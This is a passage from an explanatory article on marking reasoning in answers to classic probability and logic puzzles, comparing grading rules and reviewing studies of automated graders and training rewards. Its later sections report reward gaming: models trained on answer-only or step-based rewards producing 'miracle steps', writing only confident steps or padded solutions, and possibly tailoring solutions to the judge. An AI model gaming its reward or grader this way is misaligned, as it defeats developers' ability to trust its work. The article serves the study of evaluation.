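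An unintended rule can still be a reasonable inference. In one puzzle, the solver had to return the middle colour of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by code number and return the second smallest. This fitted every example and gave the correct answer, though it would fail on many similar puzzles. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider such rules incorrect. If only rules that fail the examples count as faulty, o3's share of faulty rules drops from 27% to 6%, close to the human 4%. People saw pictures instead of numbers, so they had no code numbers to sort. About a fifth of the rules behind their correct grids were also missing or too unclear to classify.

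In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for correct answers reached through a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching for a number that works, instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro relied on a shortcut in 8.2% of its correct answers, GPT-5.5 in 21.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 21.2% and the older GPT-4.1 in 44.1%.

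Some of these shortcuts are sound arguments. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, so this answer must be correct. Ren and colleagues still count the method as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory they wanted to test.

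Their figures also depend on a panel of language models, which they compared with experts on a sample of solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their figures as minimums. That is reasonable when about a third of solutions use shortcuts, as in the expert sample. But for a model that seldom uses them, false alarms could outnumber misses, so Gemini's 8.2% may be too high.

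When three of the strongest models were told to avoid shortcuts and allowed to decline to answer, their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instructions. The proportion of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from answers the models could not properly derive. On easy textbook problems, the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions. Human-bias problems need no harder mathematics, but textbook problems rarely contain a tempting wrong argument.

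## How to mark a correct conclusion that rests on a false assumption

A false statement in an explanation may be an aside that the argument never uses, or the only thing supporting the conclusion. A marker can tell which by removing or correcting the statement and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

### Five cases and a test

Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball problem like this: "Bats always cost more than balls. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so it costs 5 cents." The first sentence is false, because a good cricket ball costs more than a toy bat. But the equation uses only the prices in the problem, so the answer is still 5 cents without that sentence. The reply that misstates how many babies the large hospital delivers is similar. Both arguments deserve full marks for reasoning, perhaps with a note about the factual error.

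The explanation that "feminists do not work in banks" fails the same test. Its premise is an *essential assumption*, meaning the stated argument doesn't reach its conclusion without it. The argument still fails if the premise is corrected to "few feminists work in banks".

Correcting a false premise can sometimes save an argument that would fail if the premise were deleted. The explanation that adding a detail always makes a description less probable fails without its premise, as does the one about feminists and banks. But replacing "always less probable" with "never more probable" turns the premise into the conjunction rule. This explanation might therefore lose a mark for overstating a good rule, while the one about feminists and banks deserves a lower mark because it wasn't based on a good rule.

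A marker can also correct too much, because enough rewriting can turn any bad argument for a true conclusion into a good one. Fallis and Lewis (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give an example from the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, who analysed a Monty Hall game in which the car is more likely to be behind some doors than others. Rosenhouse concluded that the best plan is to pick the least likely door and then switch. He was right, but his argument relied on the false claim that opening a door never changes the chance that the first pick was correct. Fallis and Lewis prove his conclusion another way, but their proof doesn't make his argument sound. The marker should therefore change as little of the original argument as possible.

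Two errors can cancel each other out, as in this answer: "The bat costs $1.00, which leaves 10 cents. There are two items, so the ball costs half of that, 5 cents." The bat actually costs $1.05, and there is no reason to halve what is left, because only the ball remains to be paid for. If the marker corrects only the price of the bat, 5 cents are left, and halving that gives 2.5. Correcting only the halving gives 10 cents. It's important to correct the errors one at a time, because correcting both at once gives 5 cents again and makes them look harmless.

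In another kind of answer, the argument is valid but uses a premise that the question doesn't supply. A model might write about the Monty Hall problem, "The host likes contestants and offers a switch only to those who picked a goat, so switch." The advice is correct, and the inference is valid because switching would always win if the host behaved like that. But nothing in the puzzle supports the premise, and the argument fails without it. We can't quite call the premise false, since the game is imaginary and the puzzle doesn't mention the host's feelings. A marker could give credit for the inference but not for the premise. Asking for the probability of winning by switching would also expose the problem, because this argument gives 100% instead of 2/3.

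An answer may leave a true assumption unstated. For example, answering the Linda problem with "Bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller" leaves out the premise that Linda might be a bank teller and not a feminist. The marker should add the premise instead of removing anything, and give the answer full marks.

### A host who opens a door at random

It can be hard to tell an unstated assumption from a gap in the reasoning. Fallis and Lewis cite more than 20 books, articles and websites, many by mathematicians and philosophers, that give bad arguments for switching in the Monty Hall problem. One of these arguments starts from the 1/3 chance that the contestant's door has the car. The host isn't allowed to open that door, so the contestant learns nothing about it when the host opens another. The contestant's door therefore keeps its 1/3 chance, and the other closed door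 must have the remaining 2/3. A model trained on such explanations could easily repeat them.

The argument leaves out the fact that the host always avoids the car. Fallis and Lewis think it is too generous to excuse this as an unstated assumption just because everyone knows how the game works. They give three reasons. Filling the gap takes Bayes' rule or something equivalent, so the omission is very large. The argument also presents its conclusion as following from the fact that the host can't open the contestant's door, but the conclusion doesn't follow from that. And even if the person giving the argument has worked through the missing steps, most of the audience probably hasn't. Their view seems right for marking too, since a marker has only the written argument.

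To see that the step is invalid, suppose the host doesn't know where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random, and happens to show a goat. He still can't open the contestant's door, so the argument would again give 2/3 for switching.

In 300 such games, the contestant's first pick has the car in about 100, and the host then always shows a goat. In the other 200, he shows the car by accident in about 100 and a goat in about 100. So he shows a goat in 200 games, and the first pick has the car in half of them. As a formula, the chance that the first pick is right once a goat has appeared is

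(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

If the host knows where the car is and avoids it, he always shows a goat, so the factor of 1/2 becomes 1 and the result is 1/3. An answer of 2/3 for switching is therefore right only if the host knowingly avoids the car.

The same mistake can occur outside game shows. Fallis and Lewis imagine someone who has lost their keys, which could be in their pockets, backpack or car. If the three places were equally likely and the pockets turn out to be empty, the chance that the keys are in the car rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the person hasn't searched it. Someone who thinks that the chance for an unsearched place can't change would leave it at 1/3.

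### The answer key's own assumptions

The standard answer to the Monty Hall problem also depends on assumptions that the usual wording leaves out. In the version the columnist Marilyn vos Savant made famous in 1990, the host knows where the car is and opens a door with a goat, but the wording doesn't say that he always does this. If he opened a door only when the contestant had already picked the car, switching would always lose. Fallis and Lewis think readers can reasonably assume he follows the same procedure in every game, and most of vos Savant's critics apparently understood the puzzle that way.

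Switching may not win with probability exactly 2/3, even if the host always avoids the car. When the contestant has picked the car, the host can open either of the other doors, and he may prefer one of them. Rosenthal (2005) calculates the effect of this preference in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*. If the contestant picks door 1, the host must open door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and he opens it with probability p when the car is behind door 1. Once he has opened door 3, switching wins with probability 1/(1 + p). This is 2/3 if he chooses at random (p = 1/2), but only 1/2 if he always opens door 3 when he can (p = 1).

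Since 1/(1 + p) is never less than 1/2, the advice to switch requires weaker assumptions than the figure of 2/3 does. It still requires that the doors be about equally likely to have the car at the start. Fallis and Lewis describe a game in which doors 1, 2 and 3 have the car with probabilities 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15. The contestant picks door 1, and the host, who chooses at random when he has a choice, opens door 3. Doors 1 and 2 then have weights of 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/30 and 2/15 × 1 = 4/30, so staying wins five times in nine.

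Experts also disagree about particular wordings. Rosenthal describes a host who slips on a banana peel and pushes open a door that happens not to have the car, and he gives 1/2 as the answer. Pynes, in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, argues that this puzzle is logically equivalent to the original and offers another version in which the chances really are equal. Rosenthal's answer seems right if the host could have fallen against the door with the car, but the answer would be 2/3 if he was certain to hit a door with a goat.

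When a question leaves such details open, a marker shouldn't reject an answer just for adding an assumption, since the answer key adds one too. It is fairer to check whether the answer states its assumption, whether the question's wording allows it, and whether the conclusion follows. An answer of 1/2 with the stated assumption that the host opened a door at random would then be correct for a question that doesn't describe the host. The permissive marking of the riddles similarly accepted unexpected answers that fitted the text.

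### What "probable" and "if" mean

In the Linda problem, the answer key assumes that "probable" means mathematical probability. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) objects that the word also has ordinary meanings such as "plausible", and that sensible readers use the context to decide which applies. A feminist bank teller may make a more plausible story than a plain bank teller, and saying so breaks no rule of probability. More radically, he objects that some statisticians think probability applies only to repeated events, in which case the conjunction rule doesn't apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller.

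Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, add that people expect the information in a question to be relevant. Linda's biography is irrelevant if the answer depends only on the conjunction rule, so readers look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it useful. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 students in Munich rank the options and then explain "probable" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the conjunction rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. But the students explained the word after ranking the options, so some may have picked a meaning that justified their answers, as people seem to have done in Wason and Evans's experiments.

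Asking how many people fit each description avoids the word "probable". Gigerenzer reports that this reduces the error rate from about 85% to 20% or less. He and Hertwig think this is because "how many" is clearer than "probable", while Kahneman and Tversky thought that counts make it easier to notice that one group contains the other. The lower error rate fits both explanations.

Hertwig and Kahneman then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They gave different students different groups to estimate, so that no student could compare the two. Kahneman expected people to still judge each group by how well it matched Linda's description. Hertwig suspected that some would read "bank tellers and feminists" as all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, just as "friends and colleagues" can mean both groups. He proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are active in the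 feminist movement".

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), the results depended on what else the students had to estimate. When they also estimated the number of high school teachers, their averages for 100 people like Linda were 24.6 bank tellers and 40.2 feminist bank tellers in the clearer wording. With no other group to estimate, the averages were almost the same (21.4 and 21.8). When students also had to estimate and rank five other groups, the difference returned (14.3 and 22.8).

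Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the version without other groups with 1,032 people online. This time the averages clearly differed, at 9.9 bank tellers and 19.6 feminist bank tellers in the clearer wording. The original wording gave 18.8, so an ambiguous "and" doesn't seem to explain the result. But they found no such error for James, the rebellious son of two artists, where the averages were 18.4 Republicans and 15.6 people who were both Republicans and artists.

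Gigerenzer would reply that nobody in such an experiment contradicts themselves, because each person sees only one of the two groups. That is fair, but the error also appears when the same people judge both options. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, note that researchers have controlled for misreadings of "bank teller", "probable" and "and" in such experiments, and that none of these controls has made the error disappear. So misreading probably explains some, but not all, of the wrong answers to the Linda problem. The simplest solution when testing language models is to state the intended meaning, as Peruchini and Teixeira did by telling the chatbots that they were taking a probability test.

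The answer key for Wason's task lists A and 7 as the correct cards, on the assumption that a single exception would refute the rule "if a card has an A, it has a 3". In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people instead want to find out whether the two symbols tend to go together. They also assumed that people expect both symbols to be rare. On this account, A and 3 are the most informative cards, and people usually choose them.

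Suppose that one card in ten has an A, one in ten has a 3, and the two are equally likely to always go together or to be unrelated. If they always go together, the 3 certainly has an A behind it, but if they are unrelated, the chance is only 10%, so turning over the 3 is very informative. The 7 can't have an A behind it if the two always go together, and has a 10% chance of one if they are unrelated. An A there would prove they are unrelated, but 95% of the time there won't be one, and the probability that they always go together then rises only from 50% to 53%.

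*Cognitive bias in large language models* applies this defence to Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Chinchilla chose the standard answer at most about half the time and often turned over the card that people wrongly choose. The paper argues that anyone who accepts Oaksford and Chater's account of people has no more reason to call Chinchilla biased than to call people biased. Chinchilla gave the standard answers much more often after some training on them, so it could evidently learn the logical reading.

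The defence works best when the rule is about the world in general and the cards are a sample. It's weaker when the instructions say the rule covers only the four cards on the table, because then the 7 could break the rule and the 3 could not. The logician Johan van Benthem also reports a psychologist's remark that no participant they had met rejected the standard solution after hearing it explained. This is only an anecdote, and the participants may have been deferring to an expert, but it suggests that many of them didn't have a different reading firmly in mind.

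### Four marking rules applied to the same answers

Suppose a Monty Hall question includes the rules that the host always opens a door the contestant didn't pick and reveals a goat, and that he chooses at random if both of those doors have goats. The contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. The correct answer for the probability that the car is behind door 2 is 2/3.

Answer-only grading gives one point for a correct answer, such as 2/3, whatever the explanation. A stricter rule gives the point only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. A third method scores them separately, with one point for the answer and one for the reasoning. Li, Fang and colleagues (*Judge Before Answer*, 2025) used separate scores to train a model to notice false assumptions in questions about images, because a model can reach the right answer through flawed or coincidental reasoning.

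School mathematics exams often use a form of *step grading*, which marks each step of the written reasoning as well as the answer. In Britain, for example, examiners typically give method marks for a suitable approach and accuracy marks for correct results. If a student makes an early mistake and then works correctly from it, the examiner may carry the error forward and still award the later marks. The student who misreads the base rate in the medical-test problem as 10%, and calculates 50% correctly from that figure, would lose only about one mark.

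For the Monty Hall question, such a scheme might give one mark for using the fact that the host never opens the door with the car, one for comparing how likely he was to open door 3 depending on where the car was, and one for an answer that follows from the comparison. The table applies all four rules to five replies.

| Reply | Answer only | Both right | Separate (answer, reasoning) | School marks (out of 3) |
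|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He opens door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1 and always if it is behind door 2, so 2/3." | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| "He had to avoid the car, so 2/3." | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1, 0 or 1 | 1 |
| "He can't open my door, so its chance stays at 1/3 and the other door has 2/3." | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| "He picked a door at random, so he was equally likely to show this goat with the car behind door 1 or door 2. The answer is 1/2." | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |
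| "Two doors are left, so 1/2." | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The reply about a random host gets two school marks despite its wrong answer, because it makes one false assumption and then reasons correctly. The reply "He can't open my door" gets none, although its answer is right. The very short reply is the hardest to mark because the writer may have made the full comparison without writing it down, or may only remember that the host avoiding the car somehow matters.

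Suppose two models answer the question ten times each. Model A gives the full comparison three times, "He can't open my door" six times, and "Two doors are left" once. Model B gives the full comparison six times and assumes a random host four times.

| Marking rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 9 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Both right | 3 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Separate scores | 9 for answers, 3 for reasoning | 6 for answers, 6 for reasoning |
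| School marks | 9 out of 30 | 26 out of 30 |

Model A scores much higher than Model B if only the answers count, but lower if the reasoning must also be right. Adding the separate scores gives each model 12 points, so the ranking depends on whether answers or reasoning get more weight. Model B is far ahead under the school marks, because it gets 18 points from the full comparisons and another 8 for correct reasoning about the wrong kind of host.

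The ranking by answers alone would also change if the next question were about a host who opens a door at random. If both models kept using the same arguments, Model A would answer 2/3 six times, which is wrong for this host. Its other four answers would be right, but one of them only because the argument "Two doors are left" happens to give the correct answer here. Model B would be right all ten times.

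### Choosing a marking rule

The main advantages of answer-only grading are that it takes little work and that different markers will nearly always agree. Markers also don't have to guess what a short explanation meant. If a company only needs correct answers, and its questions will closely resemble those in the test, Model A is the better choice, because it is right nine times in ten while the other model, which writes better explanations, is right six times in ten.

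But this holds only if future questions have the same features as the test. The argument Model A uses most works only because the host avoids the car, and its high score doesn't show how it would do if he didn't. Marking the reasoning can reveal this reliance on the host's behaviour before it leads to wrong answers. That is especially useful when nobody can test every situation a model will face, or when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

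Marks for reasoning don't perfectly predict how a model will do on altered versions of a problem either. In Peruchini and Teixeira's experiment, ChatGPT explained the short Linda problem correctly almost every time but often got the long version wrong. A model can repeat a good explanation for a familiar question and still fail to apply it to a slightly different one. So it's better to both mark the reasoning and test altered versions than to rely on either alone.

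The more serious objection is that marking the reasoning can penalise good arguments that are short or unusual. A model that writes only "1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10, and 0.10 / 2 = 0.05" may have subtracted the dollar difference and split the rest between two equal prices, which is a valid method. But a model that made the two cancelling errors could have written the same line, so a marker who sees only that line has to credit both or penalise both. Many school mark schemes give full marks to a correct answer unless the working is clearly wrong, which protects students who write little but also rewards lucky guesses. Asking the model to explain the doubtful step is fairer than assuming it made an error, provided the marker remembers that the new explanation may not describe how the model got the answer.

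Unusual methods cause a similar problem. The model that found six consecutive primes by testing numbers near the sixth root argued soundly, but not in the way the researchers wanted. A marker should penalise it only if the question asked for a particular method. Marking explanations also takes more time and judgement, and automated graders make mistakes, which the next section discusses.

Grading only the answer is enough for most everyday uses where people need nothing more, as long as the test covers the situations that will come up. Requiring both the answer and the reasoning to be right is better when people also need the explanation, as they do from a maths tutor, or when a model must handle cases that nobody has tested. A tutor who teaches that the chance of a prize being behind an unopened door can't change will do harm even if every final answer is correct.

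Separate scores for answers and reasoning are best for research because they keep information that the other rules discard. Researchers should also report how often each of the four combinations of answer and reasoning occurred. If a model gives nine correct answers and three sound explanations, those totals don't show whether the three explanations came with correct answers. Sound reasoning can come with a wrong answer, as it did in Bard's replies to the stamp problem.

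School marks are most useful for finding where a model makes mistakes. Model B's 26 out of 30 suggests that it can compare the possibilities correctly but sometimes makes a false assumption about the host, which a clearer prompt might fix. The score is a poor measure of reliability, though, because four of the model's ten answers were wrong.

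## Checking the steps, and how a correct answer misleads the checker

Because grading reasoning steps takes a lot of work, researchers often have a language model do it. These automated graders are good at catching bad reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but they often approve bad reasoning that leads to a correct one.

### Marking one step at a time

A grader first splits the written reasoning into steps, often one per sentence, and lists the premises each step uses, which may come from the question, earlier steps or general knowledge. The grader then checks whether each step's premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them, and records the first step that fails either check. Later steps may depend on the failed one, so counting their errors too could penalise the same mistake several times.

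The table applies this procedure to the bad argument for switching in the Monty Hall problem, using the version of the question that states all the host's rules.

| Step | Premises | Premises true? | Conclusion follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My door has a 1/3 chance of having the car." | The car is equally likely to be behind each door | Yes | Yes |
| "The host can't open my door, so its chance is still 1/3 after he opens door 3." | My door started with a 1/3 chance, and the host never opens it | Yes | No |
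| "So door 2 has the other 2/3." | My door has a 1/3 chance, and door 3 has a goat | Yes | Yes |

The step about the host fails even though its conclusion is true, because it never uses the fact that he avoids the car. Every claim in the argument is true, so a grader who checked only the truth of each claim would find nothing wrong. (Whether the written steps actually produced the answer is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

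Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, graded steps in much the same way. They wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, keeping the structure but changing the answers. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river without using a bridge or getting its fur wet. The usual solution is that the river is frozen, but the variant takes place on a hot, rainy day. OpenAI's o3, the best of six commercial models, solved 60% of the variants, and GPT-4o solved 30%.

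The step analysis used 50 solutions from five small open models, with each sentence counted as a step. The table shows the range across the five models.

| Type of step | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Correct premise, correct conclusion that follows from it | 46–51% |
| Wrong conclusion, from a correct or incorrect premise | 25–35% |
| Flawed premise, correct conclusion | under 6% |
| Repeats a clue or an earlier finding | 17–19% |

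Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a correct conclusion from a flawed premise "fortuitous correctness". They count a true premise as flawed if it is too weak to support the conclusion, so the faulty Monty Hall step would belong in this category.

A rate of under 6% per step can still affect many explanations, because each has many steps. If 5% of steps were like this and they occurred independently, 46% of explanations with 12 steps would contain at least one. The under-6% rate also covers solutions with incorrect answers, so we can't infer from it how many correct answers depend on such a step.

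They also had GPT-4o classify the steps, with detailed instructions and one worked example. It agreed with people only 71% of the time, and a grader that called every step sound would have agreed about half the time. With that much disagreement, it can't reliably measure a category that makes up less than 6% of steps. By comparison, their automated marker for final answers agreed with people about 96% of the time.

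### When the answer is right

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models notice bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer. They took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions and made 1,001 flawed versions without changing the final answers. In some, they deleted an essential step or shuffled the steps. In others, they replaced the solution with a circular argument in academic language, or removed from the question a fact that the solution needed.

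Nine models graded these solutions from 0 to 3. Their instructions listed logical leaps as a fault and included a shuffled solution that deserved a 1. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if a flawed solution got less than 3 or a flawless one got a 3.

Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. Each also correctly graded at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and at least 97.4% of those with both wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. But when the reasoning was flawed and the answer was correct, o1 graded only 25.2% of solutions correctly, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this, because the models wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving the problems.

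Sun and colleagues also tested 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of their problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions with correct answers. People were only slightly worse at grading than at solving, and they graded better than most of the models. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because people saw only school-level problems, while the models also had to grade solutions to competition problems, which were harder for them.

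Some of the models' generous grades are also defensible. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution correctly finds that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then says he rode 25 miles between stops without writing 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 noticed the omission and gave full marks, as some teachers would. People scored close to chance on solutions with a missing step, so the low scores partly reflect the disagreement, discussed in the previous section, about what a grader should count as a fault.

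But the models' written reasoning suggests that the correct answer also influenced them. In one shuffled solution, about a man watching a 52-hour show, the total for the first three days appears after a step that uses it. When grading it, GPT-5.4 first noted that the final answer, 19 hours, was correct. It then recalculated every number, found that they all matched, and gave full marks. It mentioned the scrambled order but called it only "not ideal", despite the example in its instructions.

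Written reasoning may not reflect what determined the grade, so Sun and colleagues also examined the internal activity of four open models. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use this activity to predict a property of the input, to recognise valid reasoning. The training used only solutions that the model had judged correctly. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the best probe correctly classified about 89% of new solutions of this kind, but it did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted as valid. As the model wrote its evaluation of these flawed solutions, a similar probe's estimated probability that the reasoning was valid rose from about 50% to over 80%.

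Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that a correct answer gradually overrides the model's internal representation of bad reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the probes may have learned to predict the model's verdict, because valid reasoning in their training examples always came with a verdict of "correct" and invalid reasoning with "incorrect". Such probes would fail whenever the verdict was wrong.

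A probe trained on all the solutions, including those the model had misjudged, is more informative. It identified 84% of the shuffled solutions as invalid, while gpt-oss-20b itself identified only 23%. The model evidently had information about the shuffling that it didn't use in its verdicts.

An intervention gives better evidence that the answer affects the verdict. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had approved and added 1 to the final answer. They ran the model on this altered version and recorded its internal activity at the position of the wrong answer. They then ran it on the original solution and replaced its activity at the answer with the recording. The verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect" in 56% of cases for gpt-oss-20b and 86% for Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested. The written solution had not changed, so the signal from the wrong answer must have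 changed the verdict.

The models still didn't necessarily notice the bad reasoning. In one example, gpt-oss-20b had approved a circular argument for simplifying an algebraic expression. After the intervention, it rejected the argument because a coefficient was 22 when it should have been 21, but it still didn't object to the circularity.

A correct answer may be especially likely to mislead a grader on human-bias problems. A grader can identify "bank teller" as the correct answer to the Linda problem without solving it, because it has almost certainly seen the published answer. Hiding the final answer from the grader probably wouldn't help much, since the steps usually reveal it.

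Models trained specifically to grade steps have the same weakness. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with correct answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training data is partly responsible. To avoid paying people to mark every step, developers often score a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the correct answer. A strong model can repair a bad step and still reach the correct answer, so the bad step gets a high score.

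### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

The same problem arises when developers train reasoning models. A reward for correct answers also rewards any faulty derivations that happened to reach them.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit, and the task is to find it in as few weighings as possible on a balance scale. A model weighed the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins and drew conclusions from which side was heavier. Those conclusions had no basis, because the two sides wouldn't balance even if all the coins were genuine. The model's answer of two weighings was still correct and would have earned the full reward.

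They also express the problem as a formula. Suppose that a fraction α of a model's attempts use valid reasoning and get the correct answer, and that the other attempts get it with probability ε. The fraction of attempts that earn the reward is then

α + ε(1 − α)

If α is 0.6 and ε is 0.05, 62% of attempts earn the reward, and about 3% of those have invalid reasoning. On a question with two options, such as the short Linda problem, guessing raises ε to 0.5. With α still at 0.6, 80% of attempts earn the reward, and a quarter of those have invalid reasoning.

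Researchers have long tried to judge reasoning steps as well as answers. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that graders trained on people's marks for each step were better at selecting solutions than graders trained only on final answers.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied the faulty derivations that remain when a model is rewarded only for its final answers. They trained a small Qwen model this way, then sorted the faults behind its correct answers into six types.

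| Type of fault | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
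| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for its absolute value | 15 |

Stronger models made such errors too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that the small model had solved only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was faulty in 4 of its 29 correct answers to these problems, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary problems, because faulty reasoning was likely to succeed on the 32 chosen.

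To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the small model answer without writing any steps and examined 64 of its most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. This suggests that the model sometimes jumps to an answer it can already produce without the derivation, perhaps because it has memorised the answer. But 64 guesses is a lot, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown that memorisation is the cause.

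Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer-only reward with a rubric score. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, and a small model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. Miracle steps fell from 175 with answer-only training to 50 with the rubric reward, and ignored conditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

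The new reward also helped the model find sound solutions. Each model made 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 AIME competition. The rubric-trained model produced at least one correct solution with sound reasoning for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained only on answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged which solutions were sound. Its verdicts matched those of human experts well and showed no bias toward the rubric-trained model, but it could still have missed flaws in solutions from both models. The small scoring model was less accurate, and 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10 had faulty reasoning.

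*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes flawed-aware policy optimization, a method that uses a simpler reward. A wrong answer gets −1, a correct answer with flawed reasoning gets 0, and a correct answer with sound reasoning gets 1. The training algorithm then compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, and makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

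This changes how the algorithm treats flawed solutions as the model improves. Suppose that early in training, one attempt in ten is sound, three reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and six are wrong. The average reward is (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5, so the flawed attempts, which score 0, are above average and become more probable. If later five attempts are sound, three are flawed and two are wrong, the average is 0.3, and the flawed attempts become less probable. The model can therefore learn from flawed solutions while it has few sound ones, without being rewarded for them later.

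The table compares a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way with one trained only on answers. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Accuracy, answer-only reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share of correct answers, answer-only reward | Flawed share of correct answers, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
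| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Qwen3-32B judged the reasoning and had also labelled the training data for FAPO's grader, so the FAPO model may have partly learned to write solutions that this judge accepts. Ding and colleagues also checked 20 correct answers by hand for each model and test. They found fewer flawed ones with FAPO on every test (2 instead of 4, 0 instead of 1, and 7 instead of 10), but the samples are very small.

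The GPQA-Diamond results are discouraging for human-bias problems. Even with FAPO, 42% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues link this high rate to the multiple-choice format, which the short Linda problem also uses.

It's unclear how much harm answer-only training does. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer-only reward and found that about 30% of its correct solutions were flawed throughout training. Ye and colleagues trained the same model and found flaws in 26% of its correct solutions before training but only 8% afterwards. The two groups used different judges, and Ding and colleagues examined solutions to training problems, while the 8% comes from test problems. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

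Rewarding the steps directly can also go wrong. Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about. When Ye and colleagues added average step scores to the reward for the same Qwen model, its solutions became long and repetitive. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for answer-only training. They did better when they used step scores only to select which solutions to train on, which raised accuracy to 51.7% and reduced the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 8% to 6%.

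Most of these measurements come from mathematics and puzzles, so the percentages may not apply to human-bias problems. A competition solution may contain dozens of steps that could fail, while an explanation of the Linda problem may have only one or two. The fault in such an explanation is often a false premise about the world, such as "feminists do not work in banks", or a misreading of the question. A grader that is good at finding gaps in algebra may be poor at noticing those faults. The tendency to approve reasoning that reaches the correct answer seems more likely to carry over, but these experiments don't test that.

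### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics also has a much stricter kind of grader, the formal proof checker. A checker such as Lean's accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed logical rules. It doesn't compare the conclusion with an expected answer, so a correct conclusion can't make up for an invalid step.

The conjunction rule is easy to prove formally. Let A mean that Linda is a bank teller and B that she is a feminist. Every bank teller either is or isn't a feminist, so

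P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

A probability can't be negative, so P(A and B) is never greater than P(A). A proof checker can confirm that this holds for any A and B, but not that the formula represents the question. If the question offers "a bank teller or a feminist" and someone translates this as "A and B", the checker will accept the proof, but the answer to the question will be wrong.

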